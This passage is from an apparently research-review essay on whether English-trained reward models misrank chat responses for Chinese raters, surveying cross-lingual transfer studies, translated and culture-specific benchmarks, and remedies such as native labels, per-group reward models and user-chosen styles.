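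Researchers could start by asking English speakers who read Chinese well, and a second panel of Chinese raters, to choose between the texts in each Chinese promotional pair. Because both panels would judge the same texts, neither the reward model's ability in Chinese nor the difficulty of the pairs could explain a difference between the panels' choices. Comparing the second Chinese panel's labels with the original ones would show how often labels change when only the individual raters do.

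Suppose the new Chinese panel reverses 12% of the original labels and the English-speaking panel reverses 30%. If both panels are equally careful and read Chinese equally well, the extra 18 points would come from the difference between the groups. Researchers could then check how the reward model ranks the pairs on which the panels disagree. If it ranked 80% of those pairs as the English speakers did, it would be misranking them for Chinese readers. If both panels instead agreed with the original annotators, the model's preferences would match neither group's.

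The reverse test is easier to staff. Chinese raters who read English well would judge the English pairs alongside a new English-speaking panel. The two tests together would fill all four cells of the crossed design, but each language would have its own set of pairs.

Researchers should also re-rate the 29% of CheemsBench pairs that were excluded from the published accuracy scores. Chinese annotators could have split evenly on a pair for which 80% of English speakers would prefer the same response. The raters should choose the response they would like to receive, without using the Cheems guidelines.

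A Cheems annotator completes about 40 three-way comparisons a day, which is 120 pairs. At that rate, five judgments on each of 1,000 pairs would take one person around 42 working days, or a team of four about two weeks. Cheems annotators also had to highlight the faulty passages in each response. If Wen and colleagues published those highlights, readers could see how often tone was the problem.

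## English-trained reward models applied to Chinese

Many reward models are trained almost entirely on English preference pairs, yet they often rank responses in other languages well. This is the best evidence that they don't seriously misrank responses for Chinese raters. The strength of that evidence depends on who chose the better response in each test.

### Borrowing a reward model from another language

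To find out what a developer could do for a language with no preference labels, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve responses in another. They didn't test Chinese. For summaries, they used ratings in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters. For open-ended dialogue, they used preference pairs in English, Spanish and Russian, and a small version of Google's PaLM 2.

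In one version of the experiment, a model wrote 64 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. An LLM judge then compared the chosen response with an ordinary one from the same model. A win rate of 50% would mean the chosen responses were no better than ordinary ones.

| Task and language | Win rate with the English reward model | Win rate with the same-language reward model |
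|---|---|---|
| Summaries, German | 56.4% | 52.3% |
| Summaries, Spanish | 66.1% | 62.4% |
| Summaries, Russian | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| Summaries, Turkish | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Summaries, Vietnamese | 63.1% | 58.0% |
| Dialogue, Spanish | 65.0% | 62.4% |
| Dialogue, Russian | 59.6% | 52.5% |

The English reward model did better in every comparison. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns to overvalue certain words in its training language, and that a model writing in the same language can raise its score by using them. Turkish text rarely contains the words an English reward model overvalues. The English reward model also had more training data, with 14,031 rated summaries compared with at most 8,741 in any other language. However, the amount of data didn't predict how well the reward models for the other languages transferred.

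Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, keeping the labels. They trained two reward models on each version, including the English original, one starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the other from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They then tested the models on translations of RewardBench. On average, the English-trained models beat the ones trained in the test language by 2.6 to 6.0 points, depending on the language and the starting model.

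The results for Chinese vary a great deal by category.

| Category, in Chinese | Llama, trained on Chinese | Llama, trained on English | Qwen, trained on Chinese | Qwen, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 68.7% | 54.7% | 69.8% | 58.7% |
| Hard chat | 59.9% | 64.0% | 64.7% | 67.8% |
| Safety | 81.2% | 82.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Reasoning | 52.6% | 79.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |
| Average | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

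The English-trained models lead in Chinese only because of the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and programming. Without it, the Chinese-trained Llama model would lead its English-trained counterpart by 2.8 points, and the Chinese-trained Qwen model would lead by 1.8. Machine translation may have damaged the code in the Chinese training data, which would help explain why the Chinese-trained Llama model did little better than guessing on reasoning.

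On ordinary Chinese chat, English-trained reward models scored lower than Chinese-trained ones, by 14 points for Llama and 11 for Qwen. In Spanish, Italian and Korean, English-trained models did slightly or clearly better on chat than models trained on those languages. The English-trained models were probably worse at judging everyday Chinese. The gap doesn't show a difference in taste, because the Chinese and English training sets had the same labels, and the test labels also came from English.

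Hong and colleagues argue that English training generally succeeds because it does the least damage to the original model's ability to handle many languages. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how similar its internal representations of them were. Training on English changed these representations least from those of the original multilingual model, while training on Korean changed them most.

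The reward models were also used to choose training pairs for a larger chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. According to an LLM judge, the English reward model produced better chat models than the target-language one in every language tested except Chinese, where the two tied.

"English-trained" describes this study's text better than its raters. One of the five datasets, SafeRLHF, comes from the Peking University project whose raters were probably in Beijing.

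### Scores on translated Chinese

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench*, the standard test of reward models across languages, by translating RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate and removing prompts that don't translate, such as requests for English rhymes. This left 2,869 preference pairs per language, of which 1,430 test reasoning, 736 safety, 407 hard chat and 296 ordinary chat. The labels come from the English RewardBench, apart from some corrections.

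| Model | Kind | Chinese | Average of 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 79.8% | 81.1% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Standard reward model | 79.0% | 76.2% |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Standard reward model | 72.0% | 70.5% |
| Eurus RM 7B | Standard reward model | 68.3% | 67.3% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | Standard reward model | 65.7% | 66.9% |

All of these models scored close to their cross-language average on Chinese, and three of the four standard reward models scored slightly above it. On average across the 23 languages, LLM judges scored about 3 points lower than in English, and standard reward models scored more than 8 points lower.

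These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do better. *CroCo* reports an average of 88.2% over the 23 languages for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was trained only on English preferences but started from a multilingual model. It scores between 90% and 91% on the six European languages listed separately, so the remaining languages, which include Chinese, average about 87%.

A weaker translation system lowered models' scores on M-RewardBench by 1 to 3 points. GPT-4o scored 79.8% on that benchmark's Chinese pairs but only 72.1% on the Chinese pairs that Hong and colleagues used, although both sets come from RewardBench. Translation may explain part of this gap, as may differences in filtering, in the instructions to the judge or in how the teams averaged the categories.

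In the study by Hong and colleagues, the scores of two English-centred reward models fell even further when the text changed from English to Chinese. ArmoRM-8B went from 90.4% to 69.6%, and OffsetBias-8B from 89.4% to 73.1%. The labels stayed the same, so a difference between raters can't explain these drops. Poor handling of Chinese could therefore also explain the similar drop on CheemsBench.

### What a translated label tests

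The answer key for these benchmarks records which response the people who built the original benchmark judged better in English. None of the scores depends on a Chinese reader's choice between two chat responses. A high score therefore shows that the reward model handles Chinese well enough to recover the original choice, but not whether Chinese raters would choose the same response.

Here is an invented pair. A woman asks how to tell her mother-in-law that she can't move in.

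> **Response A.** Tell her plainly: "We've decided to live on our own." You don't owe her a reason, and a vague answer will only keep her hoping.

> **Response B.** Let your husband raise it, since she may take it better from her son. You could help her find a flat nearby, so that she feels looked after.

Suppose English-speaking raters prefer Response A to Response B. A developer translates the prompt and both responses into Chinese and keeps the label that ranks A higher, but most Chinese raters who read the translation pick B. They may dislike Response A's advice, or the translation may have made it sound ruder than the original. In either case, the label is wrong for these raters.

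| Response with the higher score | Result on the benchmark | Result for most Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Misranked |
| B | Wrong | Ranked correctly |

A reward model that learned what these Chinese raters like would lose a point on the benchmark.

The same reasoning gives a formula for the whole benchmark. Let $a$ be the reward model's accuracy on the translated labels and $\delta$ the share of pairs on which most Chinese raters would reverse the label. On those reversed pairs, let $s$ be the share on which the reward model agrees with the English label. Its accuracy in predicting the Chinese majority's choice is then

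$$a_{\text{Chinese}} = a-\delta(2s-1).$$

Suppose a reward model scores 88% on a benchmark with English labels, and Chinese raters would reverse 10% of those labels. If the model also follows the English label on 88% of the reversed pairs, it agrees with the Chinese majority on about 80% of all pairs. With no reversals it would agree on 88%, but the published score would be the same. A model that always agreed with the Chinese majority would score only 90% on the benchmark and could rank below one that agreed with it less often.

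On M-RewardBench, $\delta$ is probably small, because half the pairs test reasoning, and Chinese and English speakers have little reason to disagree about whether a proof is correct. Even if Chinese raters reversed a quarter of the ordinary chat labels, only 74 pairs would change, or 2.6% of the total. So replacing the labels with Chinese raters' choices might hardly change the overall score, even if the two groups preferred quite different chat responses. A separate score for the relabelled chat pairs would be more informative, especially if researchers first checked that the translations had kept the tone of the originals.

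Translated tests are still useful for checking whether a reward model can read Chinese. A model that scores badly on them will probably also misrank Chinese responses for reasons unrelated to differences in preference between Chinese-speaking and English-speaking raters.

### Methods that assume a shared preference

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, tried to make English preferences transfer better to other languages. They started with Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and English questions and answers from three Reddit forums. The preference labels come from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers them from Reddit users' votes. Wu and Choudhury translated the text into Korean, Thai and Chinese and tested on 1,000 pairs per forum.

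DIAL trains a reward model on labelled English text and unlabelled text in another language, here Chinese. One part of the model learns the English preferences. Another part, the critic, learns to use the model's internal representations to tell the two languages apart. Training then changes those representations to make the languages harder to distinguish, so that the part that gives the scores receives inputs that are as similar as possible for English and Chinese text.

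| Training, tested on Chinese translations | Legal advice | Science questions | Simple explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pairs only | 61% | 59% | 68% |
| DIAL | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| Translated Chinese pairs | 67% | 62% | 68% |

DIAL scored within a point of a model trained on Chinese text. But the Chinese training pairs used the same Reddit voters' labels, so the comparison tests how well the model handles Chinese, not whether it has learned Chinese readers' preferences.

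Wu and Choudhury also prove a limit on the error in the new language. Write $\epsilon_S$ for the reward model's error on English pairs, $\epsilon_T$ for its error on Chinese pairs, $W_1$ for the distance between the two sets of text, and $K$ for how sharply the score can change as the text changes. Then

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S+\frac{K}{2}W_1.$$

The proof assumes one true ranking for both languages. If Chinese raters reverse a share $\delta$ of the pairs, the limit becomes $\epsilon_S+\frac{K}{2}W_1+\delta$, because each reversed pair can add at most 1 to the error. DIAL reduces the first two terms, but it cannot reduce $\delta$ without Chinese labels.

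DIAL may also make it harder for a reward model to learn real differences in taste between Chinese-speaking and English-speaking raters, because it deliberately weakens the cue that would let the model treat Chinese and English prompts differently.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, rely on English preferences even more directly. They start with a chat model already tuned on English preference pairs and compare it with the version from before that tuning. A response gets a high score if the tuning made it more likely:

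$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the tuned model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier version and $\beta$ is a constant. The score for a Spanish response is computed using the English version of the prompt plus an instruction to answer in Spanish, with a penalty subtracted for length. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten responses then become a new preference pair for further tuning.

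After two rounds, the average win rate across the training languages (English, Spanish, Russian, German and French) improved by 12.72%, or 5.97% after controlling for length. Further tests covered Bengali, Swahili and Thai.

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 100 of the new pairs in each of the five main languages. Its judgments matched the method's choices 66% of the time on average, and those of a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes 63% of the time. That difference could easily be due to chance. Translating the responses into English before scoring them reduced agreement to 46–48% in the four non-English languages, which is no better than guessing.

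The original labels in this study came from an AI feedback dataset, and GPT-4o checked the new pairs. High agreement would show that the method had transferred one set of AI preferences to other languages, but speakers of those languages might still prefer different responses.

### Where people judged the responses

The human judgements of Chinese text in M-RewardBench concern translation. Human translators had scored several translations of the same passage from 1 to 6, and reward models had to pick the better of two. On the harder English-to-Chinese pairs, where the human scores were closer, Eurus RM 7B was right 82% of the time, Tülu 2.5 13B RM 77% and URM Llama 3.1 8B 74%. Each percentage comes from 100 pairs, so it has a margin of error of about eight points. These reward models can evidently recognise good Chinese writing to some extent, but the test doesn't show whether they favour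 responses that deliver bad news as bluntly as a Chinese reader wants.

For the main part of the benchmark, native speakers chose between responses in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish, but not Chinese. They agreed with the original labels 80% to 87% of the time, and 94% to 98% of the time after Gureja and colleagues refined the data.

The refinement makes the second set of figures weak evidence that people in different countries share preferences. In most disagreements, the native speaker had chosen a helpful but harmful response over a refusal. The team treated this as an annotation error, talked to the annotators and updated the labels to fit the purpose of the safety test. That makes sense for a test of refusals, but it could remove a real difference in taste. In one published disagreement with an Indonesian speaker, the user wants to make tea from valerian or kava for anxiety. One response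 refuses and the other gives general guidance, and reasonable people could prefer either. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences reverse between languages and leave cultural preferences for future work.

The experiment by Wu and colleagues deserves more weight than the studies with translated labels because people rated or compared its training texts in each language. Native or advanced speakers also judged some of the final responses, making 100 or 250 comparisons for each pair of languages tested. In the best case, they preferred responses from models tuned with another language's reward model over responses from untuned models more than 70% of the time. In some cases, a reward model from another language did better than one trained in the language of the responses.

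This is good evidence that much of what people like in a response is common to several languages, but weaker evidence about style. For summaries, the judges considered coherence, accuracy and coverage, and for dialogue they had to predict which response most people would prefer. Summaries also offer few opportunities for deference or blunt criticism.

A model tuned with a reward model that has the wrong style preferences can also beat an untuned model. Suppose responses vary independently in quality and directness, each following a bell curve, and a reader likes both but gives quality twice the weight. A reward model that gives quality the same weight as the reader but penalizes directness as much as the reader likes it would still agree with the reader on about 70% of randomly chosen pairs, but it would misrank every pair that differed only in directness.

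Comparing reward models trained in different languages is a stricter test, because the model trained in the target language had a chance to learn local preferences. But it could learn them and still do worse if its labels were noisier or fewer. Wu and colleagues expect English preferences to transfer less well to culture-specific tasks.

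## Training on culture-specific judgements

If English preferences transfer poorly to questions about culture, models should improve when trained on labels made for those questions. Several teams have tried this since 2025, and it usually helps. But the models mostly learn a culture's customs, and they can do that without learning how people from that culture like to be spoken to.

### Native speakers rate answers about their own culture

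Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture for *CARE*, along with about 31,700 responses that native speakers rated. More than 1,300 of the Chinese questions came from Aya, an existing collection of questions and answers written by native speakers. Native speakers studying abroad wrote another 190 on etiquette and everyday habits, after searching sites such as Zhihu and RedNote for posts about culture shock.

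Nine language models answered each question. Two Chinese annotators ranked the answers by cultural appropriateness and rated each one from 1 to 10. To check these ratings, four more Chinese annotators each rated the answers to 75 questions. Agreement was high. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.89. (Alpha was 0.86 for the Arab annotators and 0.92 for the Japanese ones.)

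The CARE annotators agreed far more than raters of politeness on Wikipedia did, but their task was easier. The nine models differed greatly in ability, so annotators often had to separate a good answer from a plainly bad one. In a later test on Chinese culture, GPT-4o averaged 8.7 points and Mistral-7B 3.5. Guo and colleagues also left out controversial topics. One "opinion" question is whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and the model answer is that some do and many don't. Annotators can recognise that as a good answer whether or not they like stinky tofu.

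The Chinese annotators were university students, and the paper compares their pay with the US minimum wage, so they probably lived in the United States. They may prefer different wording from people who have never left China, though this matters less for questions about customs.

### Gains on Chinese questions

Guo and colleagues trained on 1,513 of the Chinese-language questions and tested on 150 others. For each training question, they paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one. They then tuned four small chat models on these pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, KTO and SimPO. GPT-4o scored the tuned models' answers from 1 to 10 against human-written references. Its scores correlated with native annotators' ratings at 0.93.

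| Score on Chinese culture | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.49 | 7.29 | 3.78 | 3.53 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | 6.38 | 7.55 | 4.16 | 3.31 |
| OpenOrca, translated | 6.26 | 7.43 | 3.26 | 3.48 |
| HelpSteer3, Chinese part | 6.13 | 7.00 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| CARE, with DPO | 6.90 | 7.61 | 4.89 | 3.61 |
| CARE, with KTO | 6.71 | 7.62 | 4.69 | 3.51 |
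| CARE, with SimPO | 6.65 | 7.43 | 4.95 | 3.48 |
| No further training, role-play prompt | 6.40 | 7.94 | 4.09 | 3.53 |
| No further training, step-by-step prompt | 6.08 | 7.67 | 3.89 | 4.37 |

DPO on CARE raised Llama's score by 1.1 points, Gemma's by 0.4, Qwen's by 0.3 and Mistral's by 0.1. With only 150 test questions, a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points could easily be chance. CARE did clearly better than each model's best general dataset for Gemma and Llama, and about as well for Qwen and Mistral.

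Guo and colleagues describe the general datasets as 3 to 17 times larger than CARE. That fits the Arabic and Japanese data, but the general Chinese datasets had only 1,100 to 2,000 pairs, about as many as CARE. Because the sizes are similar, the Chinese comparison is a fairly good test of whether the kind of data matters.

The comparison with HelpSteer3 is the most informative, because people who read Chinese fluently made those labels too. Training on them lowered the scores of three of the four models. Having people judge Chinese text was therefore not enough, and CARE probably helped because its questions were about culture. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues tuned Llama on different sets of 675 Chinese-language pairs. Its score on Chinese culture was higher after training on pairs about China than on pairs about foreign cultures, and highest after training on an even mix of the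 two. Chinese annotators presumably rated all of these answers, so the differences in score seem to come from the topic.

Prompting sometimes worked better than training. The untuned Qwen model scored 7.94 when Guo and colleagues prompted it to play a role, higher than any of its tuned versions did. The model apparently contained a good deal of information about Chinese culture that its default responses didn't reflect.

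The researchers also translated the questions and answers into English. Models generally did better in the original language, with a larger gap for Chinese than for Arabic or Japanese. The gap was especially large for proverbs and slang. It was smaller for everyday habits, and Guo and colleagues suggest this is because people seldom write down, in their own language, what everyone around them already knows. Google searches fit this explanation, since English searches gave better results for questions such as whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film or the trailers start. These comparisons test what models know in each language, but they include no English-speaking raters.

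### A cultural test for reward models

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* tests whether reward models can recognise culturally appropriate answers, which CARE doesn't show because it tunes chat models. The paper's benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts for ten cultures, covering everyday customs, values, safety and idioms. For each prompt, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

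The team produced the right answers by giving a strong language model the prompt and accurate reference material about the culture, rather than by asking people which answers they preferred. They produced the wrong answers by giving models deliberately mismatched reference material. Three annotators then checked 200 prompts for each culture, and GPT-4o checked the full set. The annotators agreed more than 80% of the time when judging whether the right answers were culturally appropriate and the wrong ones inaccurate.

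| Model | Kind | Chinese | Average of ten cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Generative | 81.4% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Generative | 80.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Generative | 80.7% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 78.3% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Standard | 74.9% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Standard | 71.9% | 71.0% |

The Qwen and DeepSeek models among CARB's top ten scored about 4 to 6 points higher on Chinese than their overall averages, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o scored only 1 to 2 points higher. The most likely reason is that Chinese companies train their models on more Chinese text. Reward models did worst on the values domain and best on safety.

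CARB scores also predict the results of tuning better than scores on M-RewardBench, the benchmark of translated pairs. The researchers tuned a chat model with each of 17 reward models and tested the tuned models on other benchmarks of cultural knowledge. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while their M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%.

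### Changing the custom or only the wording

A reward model could choose the right answer for a bad reason, such as seeing the word "China" in it. To test this, the CARB team altered answers to 100 questions about everyday customs for each of three cultures (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) and measured how much the scores moved. Suppose an answer reads "In China, offer your business card with both hands". The four kinds of change would look like this:

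| Change | Altered answer | Should the score move much, according to the researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the custom, keep the label | "In China, offer your business card with one hand" | Yes |
| Remove the cultural label | "Offer your business card with both hands" | No |
| Change the language | The same advice in another language | No |
| Rephrase | "Use both hands when you give someone your card in China" | No |

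The best reward models' scores changed most when the custom changed. Weaker models' scores depended more on the label, the language or the phrasing than on whether the advice was right.

In a related test, the team kept each prompt in its original language and translated the answers into the other languages. For Chinese prompts, the best standard reward model scored answers fairly consistently across languages, while the next two gave higher scores to English answers. A developer who tuned a chat model with either of those two might accidentally reward it for answering Chinese questions in English.

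The researchers treat phrasing as a distraction. This is reasonable for a test of knowledge, but directness, deference and politeness depend largely on phrasing. A reward model trained to ignore all rewording would score well on this test but be unable to tell a blunt refusal from a gentle one. Small rewordings that keep the tone avoid this problem, so it matters how the researchers rephrase the answers.

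### Think-as-Locals

To make reward models rely less on surface features, the CARB team developed a training method called Think-as-Locals. It applies to generative reward models. The model first writes criteria for judging the two responses in their cultural context, then gives its verdict. It earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. It also earns credit for useful criteria:

$$R_{\text{criteria}}=\frac{1}{|j|}\sum_{t}\Big[\log p(j_t\mid q,y_1,y_2,z)-\log p(j_t\mid q,y_1,y_2)\Big]$$

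Here $j$ is the correct verdict, made up of $|j|$ tokens $j_t$, $q$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $z$ is what the model wrote before its verdict. The reward is positive if the written criteria make the correct verdict more likely. The training labels came from HelpSteer3, CARE and the team's own data.

| Model | M-RewardBench, before and after | CARB, before and after |
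|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Think-as-Locals | 77.1% → 80.4% | 62.6% → 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Think-as-Locals | 80.4% → 84.0% | 63.6% → 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Think-as-Locals | 86.0% → 89.5% | 71.4% → 84.3% |
| RM-R1-7B, an existing method, retrained on the team's data | 77.8% → 79.2% | 54.6% → 75.5% |

These scores are averages over Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. The gains on CARB are large, but the last row suggests that most of them come from the training data. Retraining an existing method on the same data raised its CARB score by 21 points, to within about 3 points of Think-as-Locals at the same size. If the team built its training data the same way as CARB, some of the gain may also come from learning how the benchmark's wrong answers were produced.

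### Norms that the question doesn't mention

People rarely state the custom they want an assistant to respect, so *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios that imply a norm without stating it. GPT-5.5 turned 1,636 norms from three existing resources into scenarios in which someone has to decide what to do, and a set of AI agents revised or rejected any that revealed the norm. This produced 4,430 scenarios for 19 cultures, including 624 for China, the most for any culture.

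Language models also supplied the labels. Ten models answered the scenarios, other models added answers of varying quality, and an LLM judge scored all the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge for the test set, was given the relevant norm when scoring. Yuan and colleagues paired answers with different scores and used the Bradley-Terry loss to train two small reward models on the pairs.

Two people checked the GPT judge by scoring 100 responses and, like GPT, were shown the norm. Their agreement with each other (alpha of 0.70) was about the same as their agreement with GPT (0.73), which shows that GPT applies a written norm much as a person would. But two people are unlikely to be native to all 19 cultures, so the check doesn't establish that people in China would endorse the norm or like the answer.

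In the main test, a reward model picked the best of 16 answers to each of 222 scenarios. Picking at random gave an average score of 3.60. The larger CRISP reward model (4 billion parameters) reached 3.92, and the best general reward model (70 billion) reached 3.83. GPT judged both this test and the training data, so the CRISP model may have gained partly by learning GPT's habits. A second benchmark, CultureForest, gives more convincing evidence because it has its own scoring method. On that benchmark, random choice scored 56.9 and CRISP scored 60.2, while all seven general reward models scored slightly below random, from 54.5 to 56.2.

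A further test by Yuan and colleagues suggests why. They wrote sets of answers with the same tone and fluency but different advice. In one scenario, someone at a German workplace receives a farewell present from colleagues. The appropriate answer advises opening it in front of them, and the opposite answer advises thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. General reward models ranked the opposite answer higher, while CRISP ranked the appropriate one higher. The ranking might reverse in a scenario set in China, where people traditionally wait to open presents.

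These results are averages over all the cultures. If China's share of the test set matches its share of the full collection, it accounts for about 31 of the 222 scenarios, which is too few to measure a modest improvement for China alone.

### Knowledge or taste?

People in a culture can prefer an answer because it is right about a custom or because they like its wording. Suppose a user asks whether to give a clock to an older colleague in Shanghai. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for attending someone's death, so a clock is a poor present.

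| | Direct | Softened |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the custom | "No. The phrase sounds like attending a death. Buy tea." | "That's a kind thought. A clock might remind him of death, so perhaps tea would be safer." |
| Wrong about the custom | "Yes. Buy the clock." | "A clock could be a lovely choice, and I'm sure he'd be touched." |

CARB and CRISP compare the top row with the bottom row. To learn about taste, researchers would have to compare the two answers in the top row. English-speaking and Chinese-speaking raters could agree that the top row is better and still disagree about which of its answers they prefer.

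Most questions in CARE have answers that a person can know. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers whether they knew the correct answers without looking them up. Chinese speakers said they did for 96% of questions about social norms and 100% of those about everyday habits. CARE ratings may still partly reflect taste, because annotators gave each answer an overall score for appropriateness and could mark it down for sounding rude. But the training pairs match the best answer with the worst, which usually differ in more than tone.

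A response can also describe a preference accurately without satisfying it. For example, an annotator may give full marks for accuracy to a response saying that many Chinese people dislike blunt refusals, even if the response is itself blunt. Most questions people ask chat models, such as whether a café's budget adds up, don't involve customs, and these datasets contain few such questions.

A simple experiment could help separate differences in knowledge from differences in taste. Researchers would show English-speaking raters pairs on which they disagree with Chinese raters, with a note explaining the relevant custom. If the English-speaking raters then chose the same answers as the Chinese raters, the original disagreement was about knowledge. Any remaining disagreement would be better evidence of a difference in taste. CARE would be a good place to start because it already has Chinese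 ratings of nine answers to each question. Researchers could select answers that are equally accurate but differ in directness, and ask English-speaking raters to judge translations that preserve the tone.

### Comparing the remedies

If researchers were to find that a reward model misranks responses for Chinese raters because of style, a developer could collect more labels from native annotators, include the user's group in the reward model's input, or let users choose a style.

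Collecting more labels from native raters is the remedy with the most direct evidence from Chinese raters. Training on about 1,500 labelled pairs was enough to improve some models' answers about Chinese culture. Nobody has run the same test on style, where raters agree less and a developer would probably need more labels per pair. Labels on Chinese prompts also can't help a Chinese user who writes in English.

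*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. China isn't among them, and all the conversations were in English. Each model is a general reward model fine-tuned on ratings from one country. The method, SCPO, can discard response pairs on which the country's rater agrees with the general model. It also gives less weight to pairs on which they disagree strongly, since strong disagreement may reflect error or extreme views.

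| Average accuracy over seven countries | OpenAssistant reward model | Tülu 3 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| General model, no country data | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on country data | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Best version of SCPO in the main comparison | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Training on a country's ratings raised the accuracy of the small OpenAssistant model by 4 to 5 points, but barely helped the larger and more recent Tülu 3. The OpenAssistant model may have been worse at judging responses in general, so that any extra human ratings would have helped it. Training it on another country's ratings would test this.

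SCPO could also fail in the case it is meant for. In the earlier worked example, a general model expects 67% of raters to prefer the direct response, while 60% of Chinese raters prefer the softened one. SCPO, in its default setting, weights each label that contradicts the general model by the odds the model gives it, here $0.33/0.67\approx0.49$. Labels that agree with the general model keep a weight of 1. The softened response then receives

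$$\frac{0.6\times0.49}{0.6\times0.49+0.4\times1}\approx42\%$$

of the weighted labels, so the Chinese reward model would still rank the direct response first. If the method also discards every label that agrees with the general model, only labels for the softened response remain. The ranking is now right for most Chinese raters, but the model learns that all of them prefer the softened response. Using every Chinese label with equal weight would give the correct figure of 60%.

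*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and LLM judges can follow a description of one user's values and preferred style. The style options were long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or unconfident, and warm or cold. Confidence and warmth are related to directness and politeness, but there was no option for deference. Language models wrote the responses, and the user's description determined the correct choice, so a response could count as correct without any real user preferring it.

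Without a description, the models tended to favour long, confident responses. With a full description, which contained about 200 statements of the user's values as well as the four style preferences, the best model chose correctly about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy rose above 99%. That figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given only the relevant statements. Still, the gap suggests that a short instruction such as "be blunt with me" would work better than a long profile from which the model must work out what is relevant.

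Users could also show a reward model examples of what they like when they use it, without retraining it. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a test of such a model, in which the researchers reverse a share of the examples and check whether the model's later choices shift by the same share. This test would be useful for a group that splits 60 to 40, because a good model should learn the size of the split as well as which side is larger.

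| Remedy | Evidence from Chinese raters | Evidence about style | Can it help a Chinese user who writes in English? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More native labels | CARE, on cultural questions | Little | No, if the labels are on Chinese text |
| A reward model for each group | None in SCPO | Some examples involve tone, but no separate test | Yes, if the system knows the user's group |
| A style the user chooses | None in EVALUESTEER | Artificial pairs that vary four features | Yes |

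A style setting is the best option for people who use it, but everyone else still needs a sensible default. Suppose 30% of Chinese users choose their preferred style and the rest get the default. With the worked example's numbers, $0.3+0.7\times0.4=58\%$ of Chinese users would get the response they like better if the default were direct, and $0.3+0.7\times0.6=72\%$ would if it were softened. Native labels are the most reliable way to find out which default is right.

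### Stereotyping by nationality

The main objection to a separate reward model for Chinese users is that it treats people as examples of their nationality. Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide minorities within a country and encourage the idea that cultures have a fixed essence. Yuan and colleagues likewise caution against using their data to make assumptions about individuals. In the worked example, a system that softened every reply to Chinese users would give 40% of them the version they like less. Such a system could also insult users. A woman in Shanghai who asks about changing jobs, for example, may not want to hear about her parents' wishes just because the system has worked out where she lives.

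One counterargument is that using a single reward model for everyone also involves assumptions about people. In the worked example, the pooled model gives a higher score to the response that 60% of Chinese users like less. Ignoring groups doesn't produce a neutral style, because every response has some degree of directness.

This reply is strongest when someone has measured a clear difference on the kind of response in question. It doesn't justify softening responses on the basis of Hall's theory or a national collectivism score. It is also a better argument for adapting to language than to nationality. A default for Chinese-language conversations doesn't require the system to guess who the user is, and a user who dislikes it can ask for something else. Inferring nationality from a name or location is riskier, since the guess may be wrong and the user may never learn that the system made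 it. Oh and colleagues also warn that the same techniques could help someone tailor persuasion or misinformation to a particular region.
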